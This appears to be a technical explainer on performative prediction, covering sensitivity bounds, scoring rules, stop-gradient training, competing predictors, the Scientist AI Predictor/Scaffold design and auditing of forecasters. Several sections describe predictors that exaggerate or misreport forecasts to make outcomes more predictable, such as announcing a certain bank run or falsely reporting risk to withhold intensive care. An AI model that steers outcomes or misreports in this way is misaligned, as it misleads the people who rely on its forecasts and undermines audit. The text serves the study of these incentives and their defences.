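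In the company founder's case, the reaction function is steepest near a forecast of 0.66, where its slope is about 1.33. If the forecast has only a fraction s of its full influence, the steepest slope is 1.33s. The bound therefore guarantees a single self-consistent forecast when influence is below about 75%. With the founder's unread forecast of 0.4, additional self-consistent forecasts appear only when influence is near 99%, so the bound would rule out much harmless influence.

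The guarantee, however, holds for any unread forecast. If the unread forecast were 0.78, then 0.61, 0.66 and 0.71 would all be self-consistent at an influence of 75.5%. So a designer who doesn't know the unread forecast could not safely allow much more influence than the bound does.

For warnings, the bound rules out more cases unnecessarily. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.9 − 2p, or zero if that is negative, because a higher forecast p leads a town to build stronger defences. The sensitivity is 2, yet only a forecast of 0.3 is self-consistent. For a single forecast and a continuous reaction function f, a slope that stays below +1 is enough to ensure that only one value is self-consistent, because f(p) − p then always falls as p rises and can equal zero only once. The E-stability test for a constant uses the same one-sided cutoff.

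Better retraining methods can also reach stable models that lie outside the bound. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that using data from earlier rounds leads to convergence for a broader class of problems. In the sales example with e = −1.2, retraining settles at 0.045 if the last two rounds are given equal weight. With e = 1.2, the same weighting doesn't help.

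Perdomo and colleagues tested their bound in a simulation based on 18,357 credit records. Simulated applicants changed three of their ten recorded features to look less likely to default, and the sensitivity e measured how far they moved those features. With the chosen loss, γ/β was below 0.03, so only the smallest sensitivity tested, 0.01, met the condition. The researchers also tried a method that takes one small training step per round. It converged at the low sensitivities and diverged at the high ones, although none of them met its stricter condition. A developer could therefore exceed these bounds considerably in this setting. The bounds cannot be relaxed in general, because the researchers also constructed cases in which retraining fails as soon as e reaches γ/β.

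### Measuring sensitivity

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can recognize a stable model just by checking that it minimizes the loss on the data it produces. In the founder's case, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both pass this check. Showing that no other forecast would pass requires knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Economists face the same problem when they try to learn from ordinary data how a central bank would respond to runaway inflation.

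*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) recommends estimating the sensitivity before full deployment, for example from pilots. A pilot can miss the steepest part of the curve. If an oracle announced 0.1 to the investors of some companies like the founder's and 0.5 to those of others, success rates would be about 0.10 and 0.42. The estimated slope would be 0.79, which is below 1, although the true maximum is 1.33. Estimating even that slope with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 200 companies in each group. The designer would also have to publish forecasts they know to be wrong, which could change how much investors trust later ones.

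*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) provides confidence intervals for models produced by repeated retraining, and a method for estimating the parameters of a reaction model. These show how uncertain an estimate is if the assumed form of the reaction is roughly right, but they cannot reveal a bend in the reaction that that form leaves out.

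For neural networks, a designer also has to decide what counts as a small change, because very different parameters can produce the same predictions. People react to the predictions, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data distribution as a function of the predictions rather than of the parameters.

Testing each predictor alone is not enough if several share an audience. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) arranges each predictor's influence on its own and the others' data in a matrix, and proves that a unique stable combination of forecasts exists if every eigenvalue is below one in absolute value. Suppose a one-unit rise in either of two forecasts raises its own outcome by 0.3 and the other's by 0.8. Each predictor seems safe when tested alone, but if both forecasts rise by one unit, each outcome rises by 1.1.

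### Ways to reduce influence

Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate the sources of sensitivity with a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff. Moving the cutoff affects only applicants whose decision changes. The sensitivity is therefore at most the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the density of applicants near the cutoff. If a loan changes that chance by 0.2 and the density is 3, the sensitivity is at most 0.6. The bank could reduce the sensitivity by offering smaller loans, if they affect default less.

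An oracle's designer could hide a random share of its answers, as in Armstrong and O'Rorke's erasures. If the system erased a quarter of the answers in the founder's case, 0.23 would be the only forecast that matches the average result. But this average combines a success rate of 0.40 when nobody reads the answer with 0.17 when people do, so the forecast would be too high for anyone who read it. Having some investors decide without the forecast would avoid this. If that reduced the forecast's influence on the company to 75%, 0.23 would be the correct chance for everyone.

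Changing the training loss is a poor substitute for limiting influence. A developer can make the loss more strongly convex by penalizing large values of θ, which increases γ and lowers ρ. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the sales example with e = 1.2, adding a penalty of 0.5θ² gives a single model that is stable under the altered loss, but it forecasts 0.33 and the resulting average outcome is 0.5.

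### Hard searches and sudden reactions

Above the bound, finding a stable model can be impractical even if one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The result holds even for squared loss and straight-line reactions. They also proved, without any unproven assumption, that a developer who learns about reactions only by retraining may need exponentially many rounds. The difficulty rises abruptly as ρ passes 1, although efficient methods still work if the excess is small enough for the accuracy required.

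These results concern models with many parameters. For a single probability with a continuous reaction function, a forecaster can find a self-consistent forecast by repeatedly halving the range. If the resulting probability is lower than the forecast, some self-consistent forecast lies below it, and if it is higher, one lies above. Ten trials narrow the range to about 0.001. But in the founder's case, a search that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.1 and one that starts at 0.85 ends at 0.9, so her forecast would depend on an arbitrary starting point.

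If reactions to a forecast jump, the sensitivity has no finite value and the theorem doesn't apply. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at a cutoff in the predicted chance, because schools help students below it. They prove that a developer can still reach a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among the models from different rounds. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced.

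Any "no-regret" training method leads to such a mixture. The average loss of a no-regret method comes as close as desired, over many rounds, to that of the best single model in hindsight. The proof replaces the observed losses with their expected values, and the difference averages to zero because each round's data come from the model deployed in that round. The proof makes no assumption about how people react.

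In the earlier flood example, a flood is certain unless the forecast is 50% or more, which prevents it. A forecaster who retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between forecasting 0% and 100% forever. If the forecaster instead uses the average of all past outcomes, the forecast approaches 50% and a flood occurs about half the time. These forecasts are right on average, but each is still wrong for its own year.

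This ensures that a suitable forecast exists but does not determine which one to choose. In the founder's case, choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 by coin toss satisfies Farina and Perdomo's definition. The coin toss has an average squared error of 0.09, while the best single forecast for the same outcomes, 0.5, has an error of 0.25. A sunspot therefore satisfies their definition, as does either forecast on its own.

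### Prediction sets near a sensitivity of one

Some predictors report a set of possible outcomes instead of a single number. Conformal prediction builds such a set to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer measures how far a model's predictions miss on data not used in training, finds the distance that 90% of the misses stay below, and includes every outcome within that distance of the model's new prediction. The guarantee requires new data to come from the same source as the old data, and this condition fails if deployment changes people's behavior.

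Mahrous and Di Pietro ask when the guarantee can hold at a stable model. They measure sensitivity, L, by the largest change in the probability of any event. If L is 1 or more, no method using finite data can guarantee, in every environment with that sensitivity, both the chosen coverage and a prediction set that excludes at least one outcome.

The proof compares two environments. In the first, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast, up to a maximum of 0.99. In the second, it is 0.01 below the forecast, down to a minimum of 0.01. For any given forecast, the two chances differ by at most 0.02, but the self-consistent forecast is 0.99 in the first environment and 0.01 in the second. For any fixed amount of data, replacing 0.01 with a small enough gap makes the environments impossible to distinguish reliably, although they require opposite prediction sets. Each environment has only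 one self-consistent forecast, so the difficulty is finding it rather than choosing among several.

When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but can require much more data. In the sales example with e = 0.8, raising the constant from 0.10 to 0.11 moves the self-consistent forecast from 0.50 to 0.55, so feedback multiplies the error by five. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, offsetting this takes 25 times as much data. In general, the required sample grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², by a factor of 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations, the sample needed for a fixed accuracy followed this pattern closely.

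They also tested the method on credit data with simulated manipulation. The coverage of sets calibrated on historical data fell well below 90% as manipulation increased. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage near 90% but produced wider sets.

The impossibility result is about guarantees for every environment with a given sensitivity, so a particular environment with sensitivity above 1 may be predictable. Still, a designer who wants reliable uncertainty estimates has reason to keep influence well below the point where a second self-consistent forecast could appear.

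### What a limit on influence leaves unsolved

One participant in the discussion of the AI Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that a unique fixed point is probably also safer. Uniqueness removes the choice among correct forecasts, but a predictor might still select an incorrect one. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss after accounting for its own influence.

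In one version of their example, with numbers chosen here, an event has probability 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.5) when the forecast is p. The only self-consistent forecast is about 0.77. Publishing 0.9 instead raises the probability to 0.8, which makes the event easier to predict and reduces the expected squared error from 0.179 to 0.170. This is the lowest error possible, so a predictor that minimizes it would exaggerate. Halving the influence shrinks the gap between the error-minimizing and self-consistent forecasts from 0.13 to 0.04. Limiting influence therefore reduces the incentive to exaggerate but does not remove it.

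Heitzig rejects the approach more fundamentally, because people consult an oracle so that its answer will affect what they do. He proposes removing the oracle's choice instead of its influence. His objection is strongest for warnings, where a large reaction is useful and doesn't create a second self-consistent forecast. It is weaker for forecasts of bank failures, because a strong reaction can itself cause the failure.

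## Building the choice of forecast into a predictor

When several forecasts are self-consistent, some part of the system determines which one the predictor gives, even if its designers never wrote a rule for choosing. By default, that part is the scoring rule, the formula that grades each forecast against the outcome.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Developers usually use a proper scoring rule, which is sure to reward honesty only on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

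f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are therefore 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose that developers grade the system by squared error. The average error is then

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the resulting probability. If the forecast had no influence, the system could reduce only the second term. Because the forecast does have influence, the system can also reduce the first, by making the outcome more certain.

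| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Uncertainty | Inaccuracy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

The last row has the lowest error of any forecast. A system that minimizes squared error would announce that a run is certain, which would make a run very likely. In the company founder's case, forecasts of certain failure and certain success tie for the lowest error. The founder's chance of success would be 5% after the first and 95% after the second.

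Among self-consistent forecasts, a proper scoring rule always gives its best average score to the highest or the lowest. But the best-scoring forecast is usually not self-consistent, because exaggerating by a small amount d adds only d² to the inaccuracy, while the change in uncertainty is proportional to d. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for reaction functions drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being both self-consistent and optimal.

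They also limited the size of the error. At the best-scoring forecast, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the average squared error is zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5),

where f′ is the slope of the reaction function. The error is therefore at most half the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 0.25, the forecast can be wrong by up to 0.125 and can lie up to 0.167 from the only self-consistent value.

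A different scoring rule can shrink the error when there are only two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues use one whose penalties grow exponentially with the forecast probability. To keep the error below 0.01 at a sensitivity of 1, a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 has to be penalized about 17 million times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. They proved that every rule with such a tight guarantee has penalties this uneven, and that with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The exponential rule also still favors the highest of the self-consistent forecasts, so the system would announce a probability of a run close to 0.9. The mirror-image rule favors the lowest, so a designer who chooses between the two rules also chooses an outcome for the bank.

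### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

The exaggeration disappears if training treats the outcome as given. Developers can arrange this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust the model. With squared error, each adjustment then moves the forecast p toward the resulting probability f(p). The adjustments stop exactly when the two are equal, which means the forecast is self-consistent. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson proved this for strictly proper scoring rules in general.

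They also proved that training with small enough steps converges to a self-consistent forecast from nearby starting values if the slope of f at that forecast is below 1, the same cutoff as in the E-stability test. In the bank example, the slope is 0.4 at 0.1, about 1.2 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. A starting forecast of 0.5 produces a 0.476 chance of a run, so training moves the forecast down until it reaches 0.1. A starting forecast of 0.7 produces a chance of 0.718, so training moves it up to 0.9. The stop-gradient makes the final forecast self-consistent, but the starting value determines whether the result is a safe bank or a probable run. If that value comes from random initial settings, it works like a sunspot.

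Ordinary training on observed outcomes already has this property, because the software receives each outcome as a fixed number. But other parts of development can undo it. Treutlein and Hudson describe a search over training settings that keeps the setting with the lowest total error. Such a search favors settings that produce influential, exaggerated forecasts, even though no single training step favors such forecasts. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect if it tests different forecasts and reinforces those that score best.

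### Making two predictors compete

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action that readers might take. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no single forecast is self-consistent. The forecast with the lowest squared error is exactly 70%, which does not trigger extra care and so leaves the patient with a 90% risk of death.

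Honest conditional forecasts, a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it, would solve the problem. But a single predictor could still improve its score by reporting a false forecast. If it predicted 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital would withhold the care, and the patient's death without it would be easier to predict than survival with it.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. If two predictors are both honest, each gets zero whatever the hospital does, so neither gains from a more predictable outcome. Suppose one claims a 95% risk with extra care while the other honestly reports 20%, and the hospital believes the more favorable forecast for each treatment. The hospital then provides the care, and the dishonest predictor's expected squared error is 0.72, compared with 0.16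 for the honest one. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum form can guarantee this.

In experiments with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, models trained alone learned to steer the choice toward predictable actions, and their users' results stopped improving early. Neither happened with models trained against a copy of themselves. The theory assumes that the predictors have the same information, but in one experiment the method also worked when their forecasts differed slightly.

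With joint scoring, the reader rather than the predictor chooses the outcome. This suits a hospital, which makes one decision, but in the bank example thousands of depositors decide separately. They might learn from honest forecasts that the bank will survive if 5% of them withdraw and fail if 60% do, but no depositor can choose between those percentages. A public forecast of how many will withdraw still has several self-consistent values.

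### A separate program that chooses

In the Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues, a trained Predictor estimates probabilities, and ordinary program code, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish.

The Predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention, a number that someone sets from outside. If another forecaster announced a 90% chance of a run, that would be evidence that the bank's accounts were weak. The system's own 90% forecast can frighten depositors, but it provides no new evidence about the accounts. The Predictor therefore answers questions such as "How likely is a run if the system publishes 0.9?" Each such question has one correct answer given the data and the prior probabilities, so the training target is unambiguous even when several forecasts are self-consistent.

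Training uses a fixed set of data, and no rule for adjusting or selecting models may depend on what happens after the system publishes a forecast. Bengio and colleagues express part of this requirement as a symmetry. In their example, a number moves up or down by one in each period, and the chance of an upward move equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the number toward any value without being wrong. A predictor with the required symmetry cannot steer it toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer toward −5 in the same way. It could still steer toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

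The Scaffold uses the Predictor's answers to find the self-consistent forecasts. If there are several, it chooses between them using criteria that the designers have written down and outsiders can audit, which may include a lower predicted probability of a specified harm. If there are none, it can publish the forecast with the smallest mismatch. In the earlier flood example, that forecast is 50%, which is still wrong but leads the town to build its defences.

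A further check, the guardrail, compares the odds of harm with and without a published forecast, and withholds any forecast that raises them by more than a chosen factor. If a run has a 30% chance when the system publishes nothing, a forecast of 0.9 would raise the odds of a run from 3:7 to 9:1, a factor of 21, so the guardrail would probably block it. It would allow a forecast of 0.1, which lowers the odds.

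The paper sets out requirements and arguments rather than a finished system. Its main theorem shows that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

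### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Someone who reads a set C may narrow it down to any part of it, C′, and act on that part. Let f(C′) be the probability that results, and let f(∅), the reaction to an empty answer, be the unread forecast. Heitzig's operator collects all the possible reactions:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C}.

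The oracle should report a set C for which F(C) = C. The probabilities in such a set are exactly those that some reading of the answer would bring about.

A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C can only enlarge F(C). By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, an operator with this order-preserving property always has a least fixed point, a solution contained in every other solution. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it does not require continuity. Heitzig proposes reporting this least set. A simpler requirement, that the reaction to C lie in C, would not identify a single answer. In the founder's case, both {0.1} and {0.9} satisfy it, and they share no elements.

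To find the least set, the oracle starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. For the founder, this adds the unread forecast (0.4), then the reaction to it (0.31), then the reactions to 0.31 alone and to 0.4 and 0.31 together, and so on. If the process doesn't finish, the oracle includes the limits that the numbers approach.

The result is simpler if the answer has to be an interval. Heitzig's theorem has three conditions:

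- The reaction to a single forecast has no jumps.
- A higher forecast never leads to a lower probability.
- A range never causes a reaction outside the span of the reactions to the single numbers in it.

The smallest interval then runs from the unread forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated publication reaches when it starts from the unread one. Under these conditions, only the ends of the interval matter. In the founder's case, the upper end stays at 0.4 while the lower end falls step by step to 0.1.

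Heitzig also calculated the answer without restricting it to intervals. In his model, a wide range unsettles the founder, which pulls the chance of success toward 0.4. The least set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40, which would be awkward to publish. His model violates the theorem's third condition for some ranges, but not for any range between 0.1 and 0.4, so the least interval is still 0.1 to 0.4.

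Neither answer includes 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts below 0.8 and never crosses it. For designers who consider this unfair to the optimistic forecasts, Heitzig offers a variant that gives the smallest solution containing the unread forecast and every self-consistent one. For the founder, this is the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The designer still has to choose between the two versions, but either one fully determines the oracle's answer.

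The method works less well for warnings. Suppose again that the chance of a flood is 0.9 − 2p, or zero if that is negative, and that the unread forecast is 0.9. A forecast of 0.9 leads to a probability of zero, and a forecast of zero leads back to 0.9, so the least interval has to contain everything from 0 to 0.9. The oracle would give that whole range as its answer, even though the only self-consistent forecast is 0.3.

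### Comparing the rules

The fundamentals-only approach from the discussion of unread forecasts starts with the unread forecast and tracks how the self-consistent answer changes as the forecast gains influence. The table compares this approach with the other rules in the founder's case, using Heitzig's model of how people react to ranges.

| Rule | Published answer | Resulting chance of success |
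|---|---|---|
| Report the unread forecast | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Follow the answer from the unread forecast | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Report the least interval | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Report the even-handed interval | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Choose the self-consistent forecast with the least risk of failure | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Minimize squared error | 0 or 1 | 0.05 or 0.95 |

Only Heitzig's rules guarantee a self-consistent answer for every reaction function. The fundamentals-only path can end where reactions jump, and the Scaffold may have to publish a forecast already known to be wrong. However, the answer from Heitzig's rules may be an interval too wide to use. An investor who needs at least a 50% chance of success can decide not to invest if the interval is 0.1 to 0.4, but learns little from 0.1 to 0.9.

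The least interval, like the fundamentals-only rule, leaves the predictor no discretion beyond its estimates of people's reactions, and it depends just as heavily on the unread forecast. If depositors were already nervous and the chance of a run without a forecast were 0.65, the fundamentals-only rule would publish 0.9, and the least interval would be 0.65 to 0.9. Either answer could push a bank toward failure when a forecast of 0.1 would have saved it. As with the worthless money in the two-period economy, these rules select an outcome without regard to whether it leaves people better off.

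A Scaffold that selects the less harmful forecast would publish 0.1. This brings a goal back into a system designed to have none, but the goal is much more limited than a hidden preference in the Predictor would be, because people can read the criterion and it applies only to forecasts that would be accurate once published. If the Scaffold could publish anything, it could reduce the chance of a run to about 8% by announcing that a run was impossible. Restricting it to self-consistent forecasts raises the chance to 10% but ensures that the published forecast is accurate.

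Harm is still hard to define. If the bank is insolvent, preventing a run today may lead to larger losses next year, and a Scaffold designed only to avoid runs would ignore those losses. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to people and call it an important and very difficult question. A system that used a harm criterion to choose between forecasts thousands of times would be setting policy, even if each choice was between two accurate numbers. The case for a harm criterion is therefore strongest where one outcome is clearly worse and there are few enough forecasts for people to review. For the founder, whose success may come at a competitor's expense, a fixed rule or a range is easier to defend.

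### Auditing the choice

An auditor can fully check the selection step if the system records, before each publication, its estimated reactions, the candidates it found and the rule it applied. Anyone can then rerun the selection code and see whether it gives the same answer. Heitzig's rule suits this check because the same estimates always lead to the same set.

The estimates are much harder to check. As Heitzig notes, we observe outcomes only for the answers the oracle gives. Suppose the Predictor wrongly estimates that publishing 0.9 would give the founder a 70% chance of success. The Scaffold would drop 0.9 from its candidates and might publish 0.1, after which founders in similar cases would succeed 10% of the time. The published forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and the error that determined the founder's prospects would never appear in the data. Ranges make this worse. If the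 Scaffold publishes 0.1 to 0.4, an auditor learns how people react to that range but not how they would have reacted to any single number in it.

Experiments can fill some of the gaps. Erasing forecasts can reveal the unread forecast, and occasionally publishing a rejected candidate can reveal the reaction to it. An auditor would need to publish 0.9 for roughly 33 comparable companies to have about a 90% chance of detecting that the true figure when 0.9 is published is 90% rather than 70%. If the system published the rejected candidate in one case out of a hundred, the test would require about 3,300 companies. The random choice would also act as a sunspot for the companies that received the rejected candidate, deciding which of them succeeded.

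Competing predictors could make such tests more efficient. Hudson proved that if the decision maker always picks an action on which the predictors disagree, whenever one exists, the predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about every action. Following this rule literally would be reckless, because tiny random disagreements would determine every decision. But Hudson also showed that choosing randomly among only the acceptable actions can give predictors a strict incentive to be honest about those actions. An auditor could similarly concentrate on forecasts where independently trained predictors disagree and publishing the wrong number would do little damage.

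The training process must be inspected separately, because Bengio and colleagues concede that their symmetry requirement is difficult to certify from a predictor's answers alone. An auditor would have to examine the training code, the data and how developers chose among versions of the model, since searching for the most accurate version after release would bring back the incentive to influence outcomes. Bengio and colleagues also suggest training the Predictor on small artificial situations in which forecasts affect results. An auditor could build new situations with known reaction functions and compare the Predictor's estimates with the truth. Good results would show that the Predictor can handle such feedback, but not that it has correctly estimated how depositors would react to a forecast of a bank run. Nobody could responsibly publish such a forecast to test that estimate.
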